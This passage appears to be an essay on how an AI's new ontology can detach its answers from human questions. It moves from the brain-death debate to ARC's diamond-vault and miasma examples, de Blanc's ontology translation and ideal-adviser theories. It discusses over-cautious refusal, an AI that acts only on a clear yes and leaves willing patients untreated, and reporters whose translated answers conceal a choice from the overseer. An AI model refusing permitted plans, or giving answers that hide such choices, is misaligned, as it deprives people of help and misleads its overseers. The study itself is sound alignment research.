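The Virginia verdict makes sense if doctors had *found out* something about death, because Tucker would have been dead whether or not anyone had recognised it yet. The President's Commission mostly took this view in *Defining Death* (1981). It argued that breathing and heartbeat had only ever been signs that the body was working as an integrated whole, and that when a machine hides the loss of that integration, tests of the brain offer "a new window on the same phenomenon". On this view, the law had adopted new evidence of death while keeping the old concept. The commission also cited the philosophers Germain Grisez and Joseph Boyle, who thought that accepting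 the brain criterion meant accepting a theory that fits the facts, not choosing which human characteristics to value.

If doctors and lawmakers *chose* a new criterion, the court judged Tucker's death by a standard that American law had not adopted when he died. The commission also gave this reading some support when it called treating the brain as more central to life than the liver or the skin "admittedly arbitrary in the sense of representing a choice", though a choice with good reasons behind it. Critics observed that some patients without any brain function kept a steady temperature and blood pressure for days in intensive care, and argued that these patients were dying but not yet dead. By contrast, the philosopher Robert Veatch held that people die as soon as they permanently lose consciousness, even if they still breathe unaided. The philosopher Richard Roelofs replied that nobody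 doubts that a frog survives the loss of its higher brain, and saw no reason to treat humans differently.

*Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* argues that anyone who introduces a new definition of death needs a coherent account of why the failure of one organ is the death of the whole organism. In the Harvard Gazette's *Harvard ethicist Robert Truog on why brain death remains controversial* (2018), Truog, a physician, says that the Harvard committee was confident it could tell which patients would never wake up, but that it is "not entirely intuitive" that such patients are dead.

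The committee's interest in beds and organs doesn't settle the matter, since people with a practical motive can still discover a fact. A more useful test is the one that worked for jade, which is whether people who knew all the facts could have chosen differently without making a mistake. It seems they could, because Veatch, Roelofs and the critics could have agreed about everything happening in a patient's body and still disagreed about whether the patient was dead. Martí and Ramírez-Ludeña were right that everyone had always meant "dead" to refer to a condition that nobody recovers from, but that intention doesn't decide between the criteria, because these patients won't recover whichever one we use. Doctors did discover that a heart can go on beating after the brain has permanently failed, and they learned to identify patients in that condition, but calling those patients dead was at least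 partly a decision about which losses matter most.

The old and new criteria rarely conflict: in the commission's survey of four hospitals, doctors could have used the brain criterion before the heart stopped in only about 8 percent of deaths. But more knowledge hasn't ended the argument about those cases. The body responsible for the model law began to revise it in 2020 and gave up in 2023 without a consensus. *An organ transplant controversy tests 'the dead donor rule'* (Stein, November 2026) reported that bioethicists were troubled by a procedure that keeps blood flowing through a donor's organs during their removal, despite new guidelines meant to protect donors.

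### "Will this plan harm anyone?"

"Harm" depends on values at least as much as "dead" does, because calling something a harm already gives a reason against it. Suppose an AI proposes to cure a dying patient in the way the diamond was rebuilt, by taking the body apart and building a healthy one with the same memories. The owner asks whether the plan will harm anyone. Someone who has learned to see people as patterns would say no, since the pattern survives and is healthier than before. Before learning this, the same person would have said that the plan kills the patient.

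The learner may be right about every cell and every memory. Philosophers could debate whether the learner now means something new by "harm" or means the same thing and has changed their mind about what is bad for people. Either way, the owner hasn't found out what they wanted to know, which is whether the plan would do something they would want to prevent, because the learner has answered by the standards of someone who no longer wants to prevent it.

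There may be facts about what is bad for people, and the learner may have discovered one, but mastering the AI's ontology is no particular reason to think so. The predictor acquired that ontology by learning to forecast sensor readings. If the rebuilt patient walks, talks and remembers exactly as the original would have, those readings will be the same whether the plan cured the patient or killed them.

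## Ways to hold the learner to the original question

The vault's owner has alternatives to accepting whatever the learner answers. They could ask only questions that a new ontology is unlikely to affect, refuse to act on any unclear answer, translate the AI's findings back into the old vocabulary, or ask the learner to report what the question used to mean. We can test each option on the rebuilt stone, and on the dying patient whose body an AI offers to rebuild in the same way.

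### Why does the chair still look the same?

Christiano and colleagues call the most modest approach *narrow elicitation*. People ask only questions they already understand, where the right answer would be clear to someone who knew what was going on. The AI doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts or settle what an old word covers. People who take this approach accept that important things may be happening that they have no way to ask about.

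Suppose an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, while the people overseeing it think of solid objects that stay put. Someone who sat on a chair at 7:05 asks at 7:06 whether it is the same chair. Perhaps nothing in the AI's model has stayed the same for that minute, but Christiano and colleagues think the AI should say yes, because in the person's picture of the world, being the same chair explains why it looks almost exactly as it did at 7:05.

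Suppose someone secretly swapped the chair at 7:05 for another one chosen to match. The chair would look the same because someone found a good match, and it would be plainly wrong to say that it looks the same because nothing has happened to it. If someone replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute, people might disagree about whether the result is the same chair, but "nothing has happened to it" would be just as wrong. So the useful question is why the chair still looks the same, which has a clear answer even when "Is it the same chair?" doesn't.

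This works because faking an ordinary appearance takes extra effort. If someone puts a video of a person in front of the camera, the video could show almost anything, and it shows a normal day only because somebody made sure it would.

The question works well for the rebuilt stone. Two learners who disagree about whether it is the diamond would both say that it looks like yesterday's stone because a machine built it to match. The owner can then decide what to do without anyone deciding whether the word "diamond" applies. Christiano and colleagues would accept even a poor explanation, such as "it just happened by chance", because the owner could still learn from it that the ordinary story is false.

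People can keep asking the question about earlier things in an object's history until the answer is clear. If an AI makes a strawberry from scratch, it may be unclear whether the result counts as a strawberry. But perhaps people wanted one that somebody picked from a plant, which grew from the seed of another plant, and so on back to a plant that was alive before the AI did anything strange. Nobody doubts that this earliest plant was a strawberry plant.

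The miasma case is harder because the hosts' theory was false. ARC wanted a yes for the flu and a no for the poisoner, and the reasoning is the same as for the chair. Something real makes guests fall ill together, and the hosts' judgments about miasma depend on it, whatever they believe it is. The poisoner only happens to produce the same pattern. Even a host who no longer believes in miasma could say whether the guests fell ill together for the usual reason.

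This rewording doesn't settle every case. Suppose a faulty stove fills the room with carbon monoxide, which causes headaches and nausea much like the flu. The air is bad, so the answer is yes under the hosts' theory, but carbon monoxide isn't what usually makes guests fall ill together. ARC is probably right that the hosts' idea was always too vague to give clear answers, but the hosts couldn't have known that, and they probably thought "miasma" was as clear as we think "diamond" is.

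### Leaving the hard questions for later

Christiano and colleagues think there is a good chance that narrow questions are enough for safety. On their view, people mainly need AI to keep them safe while they grow wiser, and their future selves can work out what they really want. In their scheme, a person judges only the next day or so. The person asks plain questions about possible versions of tomorrow's self, such as whether that self got fed, and chooses which one to trust with further decisions. That self chooses a successor in the same way, and after many steps someone understands enough to judge the AI's long-term plans, without anyone in the chain having to answer a question in concepts they haven't learned yet.

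Small errors could add up and lead the chain to a bad outcome. Christiano and colleagues accept this, and point out that people already run the same risk without AI, because the choices they make today affect who they will be tomorrow.

Somebody could also steer the chain on purpose. Suppose a brilliant marketer who cares only about paperclips shows someone a ten-second advertisement, and five years later that person decides to devote their life to making paperclips. Narrow questions wouldn't reveal the manipulation, because nothing looked wrong at any point. ARC tentatively suggests considering all the other advertisements the person might just as well have seen. If nearly all the versions of the person who saw those advertisements think making paperclips is a bad idea, the one who disagrees shouldn't decide. The same comparison could show whether other learners would have come to see diamonds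 differently. But being unusual isn't always a bad sign, since a person breathing normal air would be unusual if most possible atmospheres slowly drove people mad.

Christiano and colleagues also argue that unclear cases won't matter much, because something has already gone wrong once it is unclear whether people are alive, healthy or happy. But medical progress can create unclear cases too. Ventilators saved many lives and also made it unclear whether some patients were alive. An AI that is good at medicine will probably produce more such cases.

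The more basic worry is who decides which questions are clear. ARC defines a question as suitable if its answer would be unambiguous to someone who understood what was happening, and that person sounds a lot like the idealized learner. The hosts needed modern chemistry to see that carbon monoxide was a problem for their concept. A learner whose concept has changed may also see no problem. For example, someone who thinks of diamonds as structures would consider the rebuilt stone a diamond.

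The question of why something looks the same avoids most of this because it is about what happened, but it doesn't avoid all of it. In a world of constantly changing fields, something is always happening to a chair, so anyone who answers "nothing has happened to it" has to know which changes the person asking would ignore.

### Acting only on a clear yes

A more cautious approach lets the reporter answer "ambiguous" and has the AI carry out a plan only if the answer is a clear yes. A natural standard for a clear yes is Field's rule, under which the reporter answers yes only if the sentence is true on every reading the old concept allowed. Of the 100 vault outcomes, the AI would then avoid the 10 in which a machine rebuilds the stone and choose one in which the stone never leaves. The owner gets what they wanted on either reading, so nobody has to choose between the two.

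Such a reporter is difficult to train. Christiano and colleagues suggest a rule that they designed to cope with mistakes in human labels. The trainer compares each answer with an alternative and penalizes it only if it is unambiguously worse. But most predictions are never unambiguously worse. If the reporter gave the diamond a 10 percent chance of staying in the room and it stayed, a person may not be able to say that 90 percent would have been unambiguously better. Under a rule like this, the reporter could answer "ambiguous" with very little risk of a penalty. Trainers could penalize that answer in ordinary cases, where people know that the answer is yes or no, but this wouldn't teach the reporter where the unclear cases begin.

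Caution gives up little in the diamond case, because there are plenty of ordinary ways to guard a stone, but it gives up much more in medicine. Suppose 200 patients are dying of conditions that no doctor can treat, and the AI has a plan for each that would restore what looks like full health. For 20 of them, the plan is a new drug that plainly does no harm. For the other 180, it replaces so much of the brain that "Will the patient come through unharmed?" has no clear answer. All 20 patients in the first group would accept their treatment. If someone described the plan to the other 180, 150 would accept and 30 would refuse.

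| Who decides | Willing patients treated | Unwilling patients treated | Willing patients left to die |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI acts only on a clear yes | 20 | 0 | 150 |
| A learner who sees people as patterns | 170 | 30 | 0 |
| Each patient | 170 | 0 | 0 |

These numbers are invented, but the problem is real. As the AI's plans become stranger, more of the useful ones will fall in the unclear region. An AI that never acts on those plans loses most of its value, and its refusal to act also harms people.

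The last row suggests that "ambiguous" is better used as a signal to stop and ask. The reporter could tell the owner that the stone is the same in material but not in history, and a patient could decide after hearing what the machine will do. This works only if someone can describe the readings in terms the person already understands, and if the reporter knows which readings the old concept allowed.

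### A corridor with one place too many

A translator could instead match every state in the new ontology to the most similar state in the old one. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes a way to do this for artificial agents. De Blanc imagines an agent whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, where its programmers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. If the agent then adopts quantum physics, its new model may not include atoms, in which case the goal no longer refers to anything in the model.

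Call the old ontology $O_0$ and the new one $O_1$. The programmers wrote a *utility function* $U$, which scores how good each state of $O_0$ is. De Blanc looks for a map $\phi$ from new states to old ones, and the map is allowed to be uncertain. If $\phi(t \mid s)$ is the probability it gives to old state $t$ when the agent is in new state $s$, the new state's score is the average

$$U_1(s) = \sum_t \phi(t \mid s)\, U(t)$$

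The hard part is finding $\phi$. De Blanc ignores the names of the states and matches them by how they behave. He looks for $\phi$ together with a map in the other direction, which he writes $\phi^{-1}$ although it may not be an exact inverse. The agent should be able to translate a new state into the old ontology, use the old model to predict what an action will do, translate the prediction back, and get roughly what the new model predicts directly. It should also expect roughly the same sensor readings either way. In symbols,

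$$\phi^{-1}\, T_0^{x}\, \phi \approx T_1^{x} \qquad \text{and} \qquad A_0\, \phi \approx A_1$$

where $T^x$ describes what action $x$ does to each state and $A$ describes what the sensors show in each state. The same has to hold when the new model stands in for the old one. A program starts with random maps and keeps adjusting them to reduce the total mismatch.

De Blanc tried this on a very small problem. An agent believes it is in a corridor with four places. It can step left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. After ten runs, the best map was as follows:

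| Place in the new ontology | Place in the old ontology |
|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 (left end) |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 with probability 0.503, 3 with probability 0.496 |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

Under this map, the right end scores 1 and every other place scores 0, so the agent should go and stand at the right end, as its programmers surely wanted.

The method is attractive because the old utility function never changes, so learning can't corrupt it. This can also be a drawback. Suppose the agent's goal was to get as far right as possible, and each old place turned out to contain ten smaller ones. If the map sent all ten to the same old place, they would all get the same score, and the agent would have no reason to move further right among them.

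The bigger problem arises if we change the goal to standing in place 2. The new place 2 then scores 1, and the new place 3 scores 0.503. The old ontology had no place between its places 2 and 3, so it didn't determine whether such a place would count as place 2. The map assigns it a number anyway. The agent will therefore treat standing in the middle as about equal to a coin toss between place 2 and the right end, although the programmers might have been fully satisfied with the middle or had no use for it.

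*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) has a similar feature. It defines a *linear ontology translation*, a linear function that turns a description in one ontology into the matching description in another. The definition requires a match in every case, so the ontology being translated into must already have a description for each one. An owner who had never thought about rebuilt stones may not have a description for them.

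In the vault, a map like de Blanc's would probably match "rebuilt stone on the pedestal" to "diamond on the pedestal" with confidence. It compares states by what they do and what the sensors show, and a rebuilt stone does everything the original would have done. An owner who cared about the stone's history would never learn that there had been a choice. The patient who gets up and walks out of the hospital would likewise count as cured. Even a fake could pass for the diamond if no action by the AI could make its sensors show the difference.

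De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, says it applies only to a certain class of models and can't handle large ontologies, and offers it to get other people working on the problem. Even if someone fixed these limits, the objection about unclear cases would remain unless the map could also return "no answer".

### The learner as adviser

Each learner so far has said what they would now call a diamond. We could instead ask them what their earlier self was trying to find out, and what the answer is. If a Ptolemaic astronomer asked how many planets there are, a Copernican could reply, "You are counting the bodies that wander among the stars, so there are seven."

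The structure comes from Railton's account of what is good for a person. *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* explains why such accounts need an adviser. Someone who wants to see a film would do well to look up the session times, but a fully informed version of that person already knows them and has no wish to look them up. So a person's good depends on what the informed version would want that person to do, not on what the informed version wants for itself. Similarly, the learner no longer has the owner's question but might be able to say what it was.

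Several philosophers doubt that an informed self can speak for the earlier one. In a 1988 paper on a related account by Richard Brandt, J. David Velleman argued that the same facts can be represented in many ways, and that what people come to want may depend on which way they encounter them. If so, "fully informed" describes more than one state of mind. A learner who studied rebuilt stones through diagrams of crystals might remember the question as one about structure, while a learner who watched a film of the machine pulling the stone apart might remember it as one about that particular stone.

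Connie Rosati objects that the two selves may care about different things. Norlin (1995), reviewing Rosati's paper, gives the example of someone who freely points out their friends' faults. An adviser who fully understands the friends' discomfort has to feel some empathy for them, but if the actual person has none, they may not care what the adviser wants. They could say, in Rosati's phrase, that the adviser is "not really her". An owner who only wanted to sell the stone might react the same way if the learner said the owner's question had really been about their grandmother.

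Rosati also argues that an adviser who could fully appreciate very different lives would have too little personality left to prefer one of them. Norlin replies that both arguments apply only to advisers who know everything, and that we could settle for one who knows all that the person is capable of knowing. That reply helps less with the idealized learner, who has to master an entire alien ontology. But the learner only has to report a question, which doesn't involve comparing lives.

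For the same reason, much of the best-known objection to these accounts doesn't apply to the learner, who can remember what they meant by "diamond" without living many lives. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. As *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* summarizes the argument, the adviser would have to live many possible lives, forget each one before starting the next, and then get all the memories back, which might drive the adviser mad.

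Two of Sobel's points do apply to questions. First, suddenly remembering a life, with all the others in mind, may be very different from living it. A learner who remembers asking about the diamond now has all of the AI's physics in mind, and research on hindsight suggests that this will distort the memory. Second, an adviser used to near-perfection might decide that the ordinary self would be better off dead. In the milder case of questions, the adviser might find the old question too confused to deserve an answer, like the host who knows about germs and simply says that miasma doesn't exist.

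Shemmer (2011), in *Full Information, Well-Being, and Reasonable Desires*, raises what is probably the most serious problem, though it looks merely technical. The adviser has to get from their own wants to what they should want for the earlier self, and the account gives no standard for doing this. If we ask John what he wants his neighbour to want, he may say that the neighbour should want to clean their shared path more often, which reflects John's interests and not the neighbour's. We can't just require the adviser to be benevolent, because benevolence means promoting the other person's good, which the account is supposed to define. Telling the learner to report the question faithfully leaves the same gap, since someone has to say what counts as faithful.

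Shemmer's partial answer is that advice has to be justifiable, at least in principle, to the earlier self or to someone the earlier self has good reason to trust. Suppose a man's informed self converts to a religion, and the information permits the conversion but doesn't require it. The convert may want the man to convert too, but it would still be unreasonable for him to do so. Shemmer then argues that an account of well-being built on this idea clashes with our ordinary intuitions.

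It works rather well as a rule for reporting questions, though. Physics permits people to think of a diamond as a structure but doesn't require it, so a learner who has come to think this way is in the convert's position. A learner who tells the owner "you were asking about a structure" has to support this with something the owner said, did or wanted. If the learner can't, they should report that the owner's question left the matter open. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, replies to Rosati by counting people's ideals about what kind of person to be among their motives. By the same reasoning, any views the owner had about how their concepts ought to develop would also count as support.

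### A watch with a flat battery

The best reply to the critics is to treat the adviser's word as evidence for an answer, not as what makes the answer correct. *Ideal Decisions* (2005) asks whether something is in my interests because my ideal self would choose it, or whether my ideal self would choose it because it is in my interests. The philosopher David Enoch, quoted on the page of *Against utilitarianism*, uses a watch to show why this matters. We check that a watch's battery is charged because the time doesn't depend on what the watch shows. If the watch's reading *made* it that time, a flat battery wouldn't matter, since whatever the watch showed would be right. Similarly, giving the learner more information and better records makes sense only if there is an original question for them to get right.

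This change makes Sobel's attack much weaker. *Against utilitarianism* identifies the attack's key premise as the claim that the adviser must never make a mistake, and *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* notes that a definition of what is good has to give a plausible answer in every case, while a method for finding out only has to be accurate enough. But the change also means giving up the idealized-learner definition, because if the learner is evidence about the original question, their answer can be wrong.

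If we treat the learner as evidence, we can also improve that evidence. One commenter on *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV* suggests giving the informed version of a person an accurate model of the original, so that it can predict the original's reactions instead of assuming they would match its own. For the vault, that model could start with a written record of what the owner said about odd cases before the learning began.

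The learner doesn't need to share the owner's values either. *Moral Realism* (Railton, 1986) discusses David Hume's "sensible knave", who cheats whenever it benefits him. The knave understands justice perfectly well, uses the concept to make sense of society, and agrees that his own attitude is unjust, but he doesn't care. A learner who no longer cares about a stone's history could likewise report that the owner did care, and that a machine has broken that history. This is harder when the old concept has to be extended to a new case, because the learner then has to predict what someone with the owner's values would decide, though without making that decision themselves.

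### The stone and the patient

Suppose the owner wants the stone as an heirloom, and would have said before any learning that rebuilding a patient kills the patient. The owner asks whether the diamond is still there, and whether the plan for the patient will harm anyone. The four approaches then give these results:

| Approach | Rebuilt stone | Rebuilt patient |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow questions | It looks the same because a machine built it to match | The patient looks well because a machine built a healthy body to match |
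| Acting only on a clear yes | The AI guards the original stone instead | The AI doesn't rebuild the patient, who dies of the illness |
| Translating states | The diamond is there | The patient is cured |
| Adviser | No, it isn't the stone you wanted to keep | Yes, by your standards the plan kills the patient |

Only the adviser answers the owner's question in both cases, but the adviser also depends most on a good memory or good records. If the owner had never had a view about rebuilt stones, the adviser would have to say so, and the owner would have only the facts that the narrow question provides. The translated answers are the most worrying because they look just like ordinary answers.

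The cautious rule works well for the stone, which can stay on its pedestal while the owner thinks about it. With the patient, the rule prevents something the owner would count as a killing but provides no alternative, so the patient still dies. If the owner had no settled view of rebuilding, the rule might block a plan that could have saved the patient, who can't wait for the owner to decide.

Timing also matters more for the patient. An owner who dislikes the rebuilt stone can complain afterwards, but once the patient has been rebuilt, the only person who could complain is the one the machine built, who remembers everything and feels fine. As a defence against manipulation, Christiano and colleagues recommend that the person who judges a possible future shouldn't be one of the people living in it. For the patient, this means describing the plan and asking for their judgement while the original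 body is still alive.
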